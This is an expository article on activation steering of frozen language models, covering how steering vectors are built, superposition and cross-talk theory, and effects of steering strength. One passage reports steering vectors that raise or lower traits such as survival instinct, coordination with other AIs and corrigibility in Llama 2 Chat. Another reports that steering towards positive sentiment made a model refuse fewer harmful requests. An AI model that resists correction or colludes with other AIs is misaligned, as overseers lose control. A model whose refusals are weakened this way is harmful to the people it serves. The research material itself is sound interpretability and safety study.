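# Steering frozen models through their hidden states, and why the effects are hard to contain

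## How a frozen model is steered through its hidden states

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. The model is called frozen because its weights, the parameters set by training, don't change. In the most common form, an engineer finds a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with a trait, such as flattery, refusal or a tendency to mention weddings, and adds a vector along that direction while the model runs. The output shifts towards the trait, at least on average. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, classes this as a transient intervention on the running state. Once the engineer stops adding the vector, the model behaves as it did before. The technique is also called activation engineering or representation engineering, and most of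 the work on it dates from 2023 or later.

### From prompt to next word

A language model takes its input as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with an entry in a fixed vocabulary. For every token the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block works across tokens: for the token at position $i$, it gathers information from the vectors at positions up to and including $i$ and adds the result to the vector at $i$. The feed-forward block works on each token alone, computes something from its vector and adds that too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as

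$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector $x_i^l$ that the model computes for one token at one layer. A 100-token prompt produces 9,600 of them in a model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's state into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then uses a sampling rule to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the following token.

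Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Anything added to the stream, whether by a layer or by an engineer, stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that an engineer adds therefore contributes directly to the output scores. It also enters the input of every later layer, any of which may compute something different as a result. Attention carries information forward along the text, so adding a vector at one token can also change the states of the tokens that follow.

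### Adding a vector

The basic operation is one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. In most programs, adding numbers to roughly chosen places in memory would produce garbage, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They explain why steering works anyway with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents features of text as directions in hidden space, with intensity as length and combination as addition. If this is right, there is a direction from hate to love that stays roughly the same across many inputs, and moving a hidden state along it makes the model's later layers process the text as more loving.

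Engineers usually find $v$ by taking a difference of means. They collect texts that show the trait and texts that do not, run both sets through the model, average each set's hidden states at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates. Three polite texts give the states (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), whose mean is (5, 2). Three blunt texts give (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose mean is (1, 1). The steering vector is the polite mean minus the blunt mean, $v$ = (4, 1). If a new text has the state (2, 3), adding the vector at strength 0.5 moves that state to (4, 3.5), and adding it at strength −0.5 moves it to (0, 2.5).

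The second coordinate also changed. If it tracks sentence length, and changed because the polite samples were longer than the blunt ones, then the politeness vector is partly a length vector, and the subtraction can't separate the two. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that real difference-of-means vectors also combine several concepts of content and style in one direction.

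Choosing the texts carefully reduces the problem. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of texts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy ends with the letter of the consenting answer, and the other with the letter of the refusing answer. They subtracted the hidden state at the letter in one copy from that in the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs, which cancels most of what the questions have in common. Some of the unwanted difference remains in each pair, because the states also cluster by whether the letter is A or B. Clusters that match the behaviour appeared only about a third of the way up the layers.

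An engineer can also learn a steering vector $v$ by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen and adjusting $v$ until the model gives high probability to some desired text. Or the engineer can take a probe, a simple classifier that detects a feature in hidden states, and use its weights as the vector.

A sparse autoencoder supplies many directions at once. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it is mainly used on models that store more features than they have dimensions. In the notation of Hiramatsu and colleagues, it computes $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ forces most entries of $f$ to zero, and then rebuilds the state as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction and can serve as $v$.

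### Layer, position, strength and sign

The equation doesn't specify where to add the vector or at what strength. Most groups choose the layer by trying them all. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effect at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Turner and colleagues tested a vector that made the older model GPT-2-XL talk about weddings. They found an effect from the first layer, which peaked at layer 6 and then declined.

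The token positions at which the vector is added vary more from paper to paper. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering only the response with steering both the question and the response.

Strength causes the most confusion, because papers measure it in different units. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two prompts by a number that is typically below 15. Panickssery and colleagues first bring the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, then use multipliers around 1. Hiramatsu and colleagues give $v$ length one and express the push as a fraction of the average length of the hidden states at that layer. This last convention makes sense because transformers rescale each state to a standard size before each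 block processes it, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the state. If $\alpha v$ is as long as $h$ and at right angles to it, the sum is about 1.41 times as long as $h$, and after rescaling the original content is 71% of its former size. States also tend to grow in length from layer to layer, so a fixed vector is a weaker push in later layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed their search for the best layer, which used a constant multiplier.

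A negative $\alpha$ should produce the opposite of the trait, assuming that opposite lies in the reverse direction along the same line.

### Removing and rotating

Addition moves every state by the same amount. Removing a direction, which researchers also call ablation or projection, takes away only as much of $v$ as a state contains:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

For the state (2, 3) and the vector (4, 1), the fraction is 11/17, and the result is roughly (−0.59, 2.35), which has no component along $v$. A state that already has no component along $v$ is unchanged. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe both operations in *Representation Engineering*, along with a conditional one that pushes each state further towards the side of the direction it is already on.

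Rotation keeps the length of the state fixed. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, pick a plane that contains the steering direction $\hat d$ and a second direction $\hat d_\perp$ at right angles to it, take the part $P$ of the hidden state that lies in that plane, and turn it to a chosen angle $\theta$:

$$h' = h - P + \|P\|\,(\cos\theta\,\hat d + \sin\theta\,\hat d_\perp)$$

The rotation leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. In the toy example, rotating (2, 3) onto the line of $v$ gives (3.50, 0.87), which has the same length, 3.61. At 90 degrees, no component along $\hat d$ remains, which is how the method imitates removal. The angle is absolute, so all states end up pointing the same way within the plane. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that this suits an on-off behaviour such as refusal but is too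 coarse for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

Keeping the hidden state's length fixed is not always best. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six methods and finds that the state's angle carries the intended change of meaning, while its length affects stability. Under strong steering, letting the length increase slightly reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8, with hardly any change in the steering effect. A plausible reason is that, at a fixed length, a large component in the target direction shrinks the state's other components. There are now many other steering rules, including the conditional, dynamic and scaling variants listed in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), but plain addition remains the standard starting point.

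### The early papers

The idea has precursors. By 2016, researchers had shifted an image generator's internal vectors along a "smile" direction. For text, the 2020 system Plug and Play used a classifier to adjust a language model's activations as it wrote. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent. Both text methods needed optimisation for each new goal.

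Turner and colleagues removed the optimisation step. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the difference to the hidden states of a new prompt. The model had continued a hateful opening with an insult, but now continued it with a declaration of love. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues independently developed a similar method for truthfulness. They trained a probe on each attention head (the parallel units inside an attention block), kept the heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted the outputs of those heads at every generated token. Shifting along the difference of means raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own direction and 31.2% for a random direction.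 Zou and colleagues then extended this work to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other traits.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The table gives the scores for the 13-billion-parameter version with the vector subtracted, absent and added. Each score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, across 50 questions not used to make the vector.

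| Behaviour | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The values in six of the seven rows rise from left to right, and some of the changes are large. The exception is sycophancy, which falls when the vector is subtracted and also falls slightly when the vector is added.

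### Why people wanted it, and what else they could do

Much of the method's appeal was that it takes little compute. Making a vector needs only forward runs of the model, without the backward passes that training requires. Panickssery and colleagues made each vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the smaller model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Both are manageable at that scale, but the forward-only method needs less memory and also runs on machines that cannot train the model. It also needs little data. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, and Li and colleagues could locate their directions with as few as 40 samples.

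The other attraction was that an operator can set the steering strength $\alpha$ to any value and change it from one request to the next, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not. Turner and colleagues also hoped that steering would bring out abilities that no prompt could reach, though they doubted that it could teach a model a new skill. The method requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sold a model through an interface generally did not give at the time.

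Engineers can intervene at other points between the input and output text. They can rewrite the prompt, or keep its words and tune the embeddings that enter the first layer. They can change all the weights or use LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to them. They can also adjust the output probabilities before sampling, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) does. Steering can overlap with changing the weights. Li and colleagues note that their constant push is equivalent to a new bias term, one of the model's ordinary parameters, so anyone can write it into the weights permanently with almost no extra computation when the model runs. In practice, steering differs from changing the weights in how people find the change and in letting them turn it up, down or off.

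### Four questions about control

When people call steering hard to control, they may mean that it changes behaviours other than the target, that its effect doesn't grow smoothly with strength, that the effect varies from one input to the next, or that the result is hard to predict. Evidence for one of these problems is often not evidence for the others.

The early papers mostly tested for side effects by checking general knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and concluded that steering made no significant difference. Their unsteered model scored 0.63, and the steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65. The score is the average probability the model assigned to the right one of two answers, so guessing would earn 0.5. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, removing nearly half of the model's margin over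 guessing. A knowledge exam also cannot show whether a vector for corrigibility changes other behavior, such as the model's readiness to flatter.

Early results show that the effects of steering do not grow smoothly with strength over a wide range, as the image of a dial suggests they would. Li and colleagues found that their combined score rose and then fell as they increased the strength, partly because a model can become perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers reduced the quality of free text, so they limited the range they used. The effects are uneven even between −1 and +1. Adding the vector for coordination with other AIs raises the score by 0.17, while subtracting it lowers the score by only 0.02, perhaps because the starting score of 0.22 has little room to fall.

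Averages like those in the table also hide differences between inputs. A rise from 0.57 to 0.83 could mean that all 50 answers shifted by a similar amount, or that most shifted a great deal and a few shifted the wrong way. From the start, Zou and colleagues considered it a weakness that a fixed vector pushes the same way whatever the input. Their alternative runs each input under two opposed prompts and uses the difference between the resulting states as a new vector. It steered considerably better but required extra computation on every run. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the variation between samples as a central problem, because vectors that work on average often have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

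If engineers could predict such failures, they could discard the bad vectors before use. Braun found that steering is more reliable where the individual differences between paired training examples point in similar directions. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested several such predictors on six models and 38 datasets. They define steerability as the slope of the best-fit line relating steering strength to the model's average preference for the target answer. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total spread within the two groups of states. For the polite and blunt texts above, it would be 17/4, or 4.25. Its correlation with steerability across models and datasets was 0.76, so it accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation. This makes it useful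 for screening vectors, but the tests used only multiple-choice questions, and the ratio predicts how far the target behaviour will move, not what else will change with it.

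## Why theory expects a push in hidden space to spread

Whether a steering vector can change one behaviour and leave the rest alone depends on how the model arranges its features. Most theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a hidden state as a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the value $x_i$ of its feature:

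$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

The values can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the last step, from values to vector, has to be linear.

This alone does not guarantee that steering will change only the target concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the hypothesis for three different claims: that pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, differ along the same line; that a linear probe can measure a concept; and that adding a vector can change a concept without changing others. Steering needs the third claim, which they prove for an ideal vector $v$. Let $g_W$ be the direction along which the output layer measures the target concept, and $g_Z$ the direction for some other concept. If $v \cdot g_W > 0$, and $v \cdot g_Z = 0$ for every other concept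 that can vary independently of the target, then adding $v$ at any strength makes the target more likely without changing those other concepts. For example, gender and language can vary independently, since both English and French have words for a king and a queen, but French and Russian can't, because making a word French stops it from being Russian.

The proof covers only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, but experiments mostly find that steering works best in the middle of the network. Also, in a space with $d$ dimensions, a nonzero vector can be at right angles to at most $d-1$ independent directions. If the model measures more independent directions than that, any steering vector will change at least one of the measurements.

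### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this. They trained a network to compress 20 features into a hidden state with 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept the five most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When most features were zero on most inputs, it kept more than five, with overlapping directions.

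*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-dimensional example to show how sharing a dimension between features can reduce error. The network stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. A decoder that checks the sign recovers either one, and fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on 0.01%. Sharing the dimension then gives a total expected squared error of 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other.

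A language model has thousands of dimensions but probably has to represent many more concepts than that, so the same trade is likely to be worthwhile. However, Elhage and colleagues were very unsure how much of their result would carry over from toy networks to real ones.

### How the push reaches other features

To measure how much of a feature a state contains, take the dot product of the state with a unit vector $f$. Call the result the reading along $f$. After steering, the reading is

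$$f \cdot (h + \alpha v) = f \cdot h + \alpha (f \cdot v),$$

so it has moved by $\alpha(f \cdot v)$. This movement is cross-talk when $f$ belongs to a feature other than the target. It doesn't depend on $h$, so at the steered layer it is the same for every token and every input.

Suppose the hidden space has 4,096 dimensions and the model stores 100,000 features along random unit directions. The overlap $f \cdot v$ between two such directions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. A push that moves the target reading by 1 therefore moves a typical other reading by only about 0.016. But the squared movements of the 99,999 other readings average 1/4,096 each and add up to about 24, against 1 for the target, so by this measure most of the push's effect is on features other than the target.

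Training can change which features overlap, but it can't make the total squared overlap much smaller than it would be for random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $N(N-d)/d$ on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs in any set of $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Here that is 23.4 per feature.

A model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats the two directions separately and shows that cross-talk depends on the product of one feature's reading vector with another feature's writing vector. For example, the writing vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in similar directions, but the reading vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) recover both features perfectly because each is at right angles to the other feature's writing vector. When there are more features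 than dimensions, using separate reading vectors cannot remove all the cross-talk. The same lower bound applies as long as every reading vector registers its own feature at full strength.

The angle between two steering vectors is therefore a poor measure of how much they will interfere. Park and colleagues point out that, at the last layer, stretching the hidden states and applying the opposite stretch to the output vectors changes the angles between steering vectors but leaves every probability the same. A nearly right angle between two vectors is also weak evidence that their concepts are separate because, as Lee and colleagues note, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles too.

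### Why ordinary text survives the interference

The model works despite widespread cross-talk because few features are active at once and because later layers can use thresholds to discard small readings. A layer can implement a threshold by adding a negative bias and then setting any negative values to zero.

We can estimate how much protection this gives by assuming that an ordinary text activates 10 of the 100,000 features, each with value 1, and that a later layer ignores any reading below 0.25. The ten active features together typically disturb each of the other readings by $\sqrt{10}/64$, or about 0.05. The threshold is five times that, so the expected number of false alarms in the whole set is about 0.02. A push of strength $\alpha$ along a random feature direction increases the typical disturbance to $\sqrt{10+\alpha^2}/64$, and the number of false alarms rises steeply.

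| Push strength | False alarms without rescaling | Reading of each genuine feature after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 85 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 3,100 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 0.19 |

The middle column shows that a push can be harmless at one strength and disruptive at four times that strength. Garg and colleagues state the general guarantee that if at most $k$ features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and every overlap is below $\epsilon/k$, then the total interference with any feature stays below $\epsilon$. A push of strength 8 amounts to a feature with value 8, outside the range the guarantee covers.

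Transformers, however, rescale each state before using it, which changes the kind of damage. Rescaling shrinks the interference, so false alarms stay near zero in the random case, but it also shrinks the genuine features. Their readings have dropped to 0.37 at strength 8 and are below the threshold at 16, so the later layer no longer responds to what the text was about. Results for a real model should fall somewhere between these two columns, because the unscaled state also stays in the residual stream.

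A much smaller push can also do damage if its direction is bad enough. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing the input by at most a tenth of the average input's length. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. But these attacks were chosen to do as much harm as possible, unlike steering vectors.

### Related features sit close together

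Real features are unlikely to have random directions. When two features in the toy networks tended to occur together, training placed them at right angles if there was room. If there wasn't, it placed them close together, and with even less room it merged them into one. Features that rarely occurred together often ended up pointing in opposite directions. So the overlap between features depends on which ones occur together in the training data.

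*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra may share some because they rarely come up in the same text, which makes the sharing a form of compression. The days of the week may share some because the model needs to represent their order. The paper illustrates the second reason with rock, paper and scissors as three unit vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, and heads and tails as opposite vectors on a separate axis. Pushing towards rock by 1 lowers the readings for paper and scissors by 0.5 each and doesn't affect heads or tails.

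This arrangement concentrates the cross-talk in features related to the target. If one such feature has an overlap of 0.3 with the target, compared with 0.016 for random directions, the push of strength 8 gives it a reading of about 0.88 after rescaling. That is well above the threshold and more than twice the 0.37 that remains for the text's own features. A handful of the target's neighbours would change a lot, but most of the 100,000 features would show no visible change. If real features cluster, steering for politeness should affect formality or deference long before it affects geography.

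Some features don't have a single direction. Lee and colleagues list several studies that found circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers, which rules out the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. On a circle of days, the vector from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way from the vector from Friday to Saturday, so adding it to Friday's state moves that state roughly towards Thursday. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, worked with a curve for release years from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2, and used steering vectors that trace the curve to change the year the model gave for a song, film or book. His account keeps the assumption that separate concepts add up, but drops the assumption that one fixed vector means the same change everywhere, so it no longer predicts that a fixed push will have the same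 effect on every input.

### Three sources of entanglement

Overlapping directions are only one reason why steering for one behaviour can change another.

Contrast data that mix two traits, like politeness and sentence length in the earlier toy example, can have this effect even if the model stores the traits at right angles. Let $p$ be a unit vector for politeness and $g$ one for formality, with $p \cdot g = 0$. Suppose that politeness averages 1 in the polite texts and 0 in the blunt ones, and that formality averages 0.8 in the polite texts and 0.3 in the blunt ones. If everything else is balanced, the difference of means is

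$$v = p + 0.5\,g,$$

the wanted part plus an unwanted part. At strength 2, it moves the politeness reading by 2 and the formality reading by 1. Collecting more texts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Probes have this weakness too. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men, from which a probe for French could also learn to detect maleness.

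The third source is the model's own computation. Suppose a later layer computes whether to use accented letters based on whether the text is in French. Steering towards French will then change the accents, even if the vector is perfectly clean and the directions are completely separate. An evaluator who counts this as a side effect is penalising correct behaviour. Braun suggests that some such entanglement may be inherent, for example between sentiment and toxicity, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment.

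But models sometimes learn links that people don't want. In older word vectors, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gave something close to "nurse". That association came from the training texts, and nothing about being a doctor requires it.

The three sources can be hard to tell apart. Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. The directions for good mood and compliance may overlap, the cheerful texts used to build the vector may also have been more compliant, or the model may have learned that cheerful speakers tend to agree. Rebuilding the vector from texts matched on compliance would test the second explanation. Checking whether the refusal reading moves at the steered layer itself, or only in later layers, would help to separate the first from the third. The source matters in practice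 because better data can't remove an overlap between directions, and even a better vector would leave in place any link that the model computes in later layers.

### What happens as the strength grows

The cross-talk formula is linear, so doubling $\alpha$ doubles every movement at the steered layer. Output probabilities don't scale this way. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how they change with $\alpha$ in a simplified model. In this model, each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and it has no layers between the steered state and the output scores. The steering vector is a difference of means.

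Under these assumptions each token $z$ has a score $M(z)$, its average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. Steering multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then scales all the probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and is steered towards joy. The scores are 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "table", and the starting probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%.

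| Strength | ecstatic | happy | table | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 97% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises to a peak and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. A token's probability rises only while its score is above the current average, and steering keeps raising that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that all tokens follow this rise and fall except those with the highest score, which keep gaining probability, and those with the lowest, which keep losing it. The total probability of the target concept's tokens only rises, in an S-shaped curve. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, so the best strength for one prompt can be wrong for another.

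They also derive the effect on the model's cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text. For small $\alpha$,

$$\Delta \text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\text{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2,$$

where the bar denotes an average over contexts of the variance of the scores. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss and a small step in either direction costs almost nothing. Halving the strength cuts the cost to a quarter. The variance is large when the vector raises some likely tokens and lowers others, and zero when it treats all of them alike.

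Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall, where "worse" means that it predicts its training text less well. By that measure, a model steered away from insults should get worse at predicting a collection of internet comments, but few people would mind. The result is also an average over all text, so it doesn't show which abilities or habits have changed.

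For real transformers, which add many layers and rescaling, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove only that, as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the output scores approach values that depend on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This is the limiting case of the rescaling example, in which the genuine features shrink toward zero. The loss therefore levels off as the model's next-word probabilities stop depending on what the user has written.

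Their experiments on eleven language models, with up to several billion parameters, mostly agree with the simplified theory. Across 12 concepts, the probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at large strengths. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge them. This frequency usually followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. In the exceptions, strong steering sometimes made punctuation the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept could become common.

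The two theories differ on what happens to other concepts. Under Park and colleagues' theorem, concepts that can vary independently of the target stay constant. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, they generally change, and most of them vanish at high strength. The difference comes partly from the vector, which is ideal in the theorem and a difference of means in the simplified model, and partly from the measurement. Park and colleagues measure the ratio of probabilities within a pair of words, such as "king" and "roi", which can stay fixed while both words become less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add that researchers can miss small changes in probability when they only count the concepts that show up in sampled text.

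### What theory leaves open

This theory does not determine how large the side effects are in a real model. The figure of 24 depends on an invented number of features. With 10,000 random features in the same space it would be about 2.4, and with a million it would be 244. Nobody knows the true number, how strongly each feature overlaps with its neighbours, or where the thresholds are. The formula for cross-talk also covers only the layer where the push enters, and later layers may cancel the disturbance or amplify it.

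*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that side effects are common in three models and follow a clear structure, but that steering along random directions changed judged scores by only about 0.007. If the thin, even cross-talk of the random example were the main problem, a random push should do about as much harm as a meaningful one. This is some evidence for the other explanations: clusters of related features, mixed contrast data, and links that the model itself computes.

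## Tests of whether one direction has one effect

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to two predictions of the view that features are directions, that a feature's intensity is the length of its vector, and that features combine by addition. The first prediction is that pushing harder along a steering vector produces more of the same behaviour. The second is that adding two vectors produces both behaviours at once. The counterexamples use common language models and ordinary steering goals.

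### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt learned his vectors by gradient descent on example responses that show the desired behaviour. Besides the probability of those responses, his objective includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Objectives of this kind have the general form

$$-\log p_v(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_v, p_0),$$

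where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example response, $p_v$ the model steered with the vector $v$, and $p_0$ normally the unsteered one. The first term makes the vector work, and the second discourages it from changing more than it has to.

One of his four tasks was to write a response that another language model judges negative in sentiment. One prompt, for example, asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. He chose negative sentiment because the example responses were already a bit positive, so a positive target would have been too easy.

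In the first experiment, he found a single vector that, at each of four strengths, steers for a different one of the four tasks and not for the other three. Increasing the strength therefore changes which behaviour appears. In the second, he found two vectors that each steer well for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

Both results can arise from a simple mechanism. Suppose the linear hypothesis holds exactly for a model that selects among four behaviours and ordinary text by comparing their scores. The steering vector overlaps with all four behaviours' feature directions, so each behaviour's score rises linearly with steering strength, but at its own rate. The score for ordinary text stays at 0.

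| Strength | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −20 | −45 | −80 | ordinary text |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −40 | task 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 | task 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 40 | task 3 |
| 4 | 35 | 60 | 75 | 80 | task 4 |

In every row, the softmax gives about 99% of the probability to the highest score. The second experiment works the same way. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the directions of three competing behaviours, and let $v_1 = 3a - 3b + 2c$ and $v_2 = -3a + 3b + 2c$. The first vector mainly produces behaviour $a$ and the second mainly produces behaviour $b$, but their sum is $4c$, which produces behaviour $c$.

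So a model could have good feature directions and still behave as Hewitt's models did. His experiments refute the inference that a vector that steers for a behaviour must be the direction of that behaviour. Engineers make this inference whenever they assume that a vector tested at one strength will have the same effect at another strength, or in combination with a second vector.

The toy model does assume that the behaviours compete, and negative sentiment can coexist with most other traits. In a real model, something may have to switch the first behaviour off as the strength grows. A feed-forward block can do this with three thresholds. If $r$ is the reading along some direction, then

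$$\max(0, r-1) - 2\max(0, r-2) + \max(0, r-3)$$

is zero up to $r = 1$, peaks at $r = 2$ and is zero again from $r = 3$ onwards. Hewitt himself attributes his results to highly non-linear processing of the added direction.

### Are the optimised vectors unnatural?

A defender of the linear view could reply that gradient descent will find unusual vectors in any space with thousands of dimensions, and that these have little to do with the features a model uses to read ordinary text. On this view, a difference of means or a direction from a sparse autoencoder would be a fairer test.

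Hewitt expected this objection and rejects it. He sees no reason to call those vectors more natural, since an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is an odd object too. He also cites evidence that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better, with less loss of quality and less apparent cross-talk. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He allows that such a definition may exist.

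This reply works well against people who train their steering vectors, because they use the same procedure that produced the counterexamples. It is weaker as evidence about how models represent ordinary text. Hewitt used an optimiser to find a vector with four effects, which proves that such vectors exist but doesn't show how often an engineer would find one by accident. Better steering along a vector also doesn't show that the model uses that vector as a feature. Hewitt accepts part of this. He notes that some directions may be truly linear, and he objects to relying on linearity in safety work without checking it.

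Less contrived vectors appear to behave more regularly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) measured behaviour against steering strength and found an S-shaped curve, roughly straight between strengths of −1 and 1 and flatter outside that range. The shape was the same whether the prompt contained few or many examples of the behaviour.

Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that someone who can see and change the states of one layer still cannot recover a unique steering vector from the model's inputs and outputs, because large families of vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. A successful test of a vector is therefore compatible with many accounts of what the vector contains.

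In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept. If it does, breaking the vector down with a sparse autoencoder should bring up the dictionary entry for the same concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. The matching entry was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The test also depends on the dictionary, because even an ideal vector would fail if the autoencoder split the concept over many entries or labeled an entry badly.

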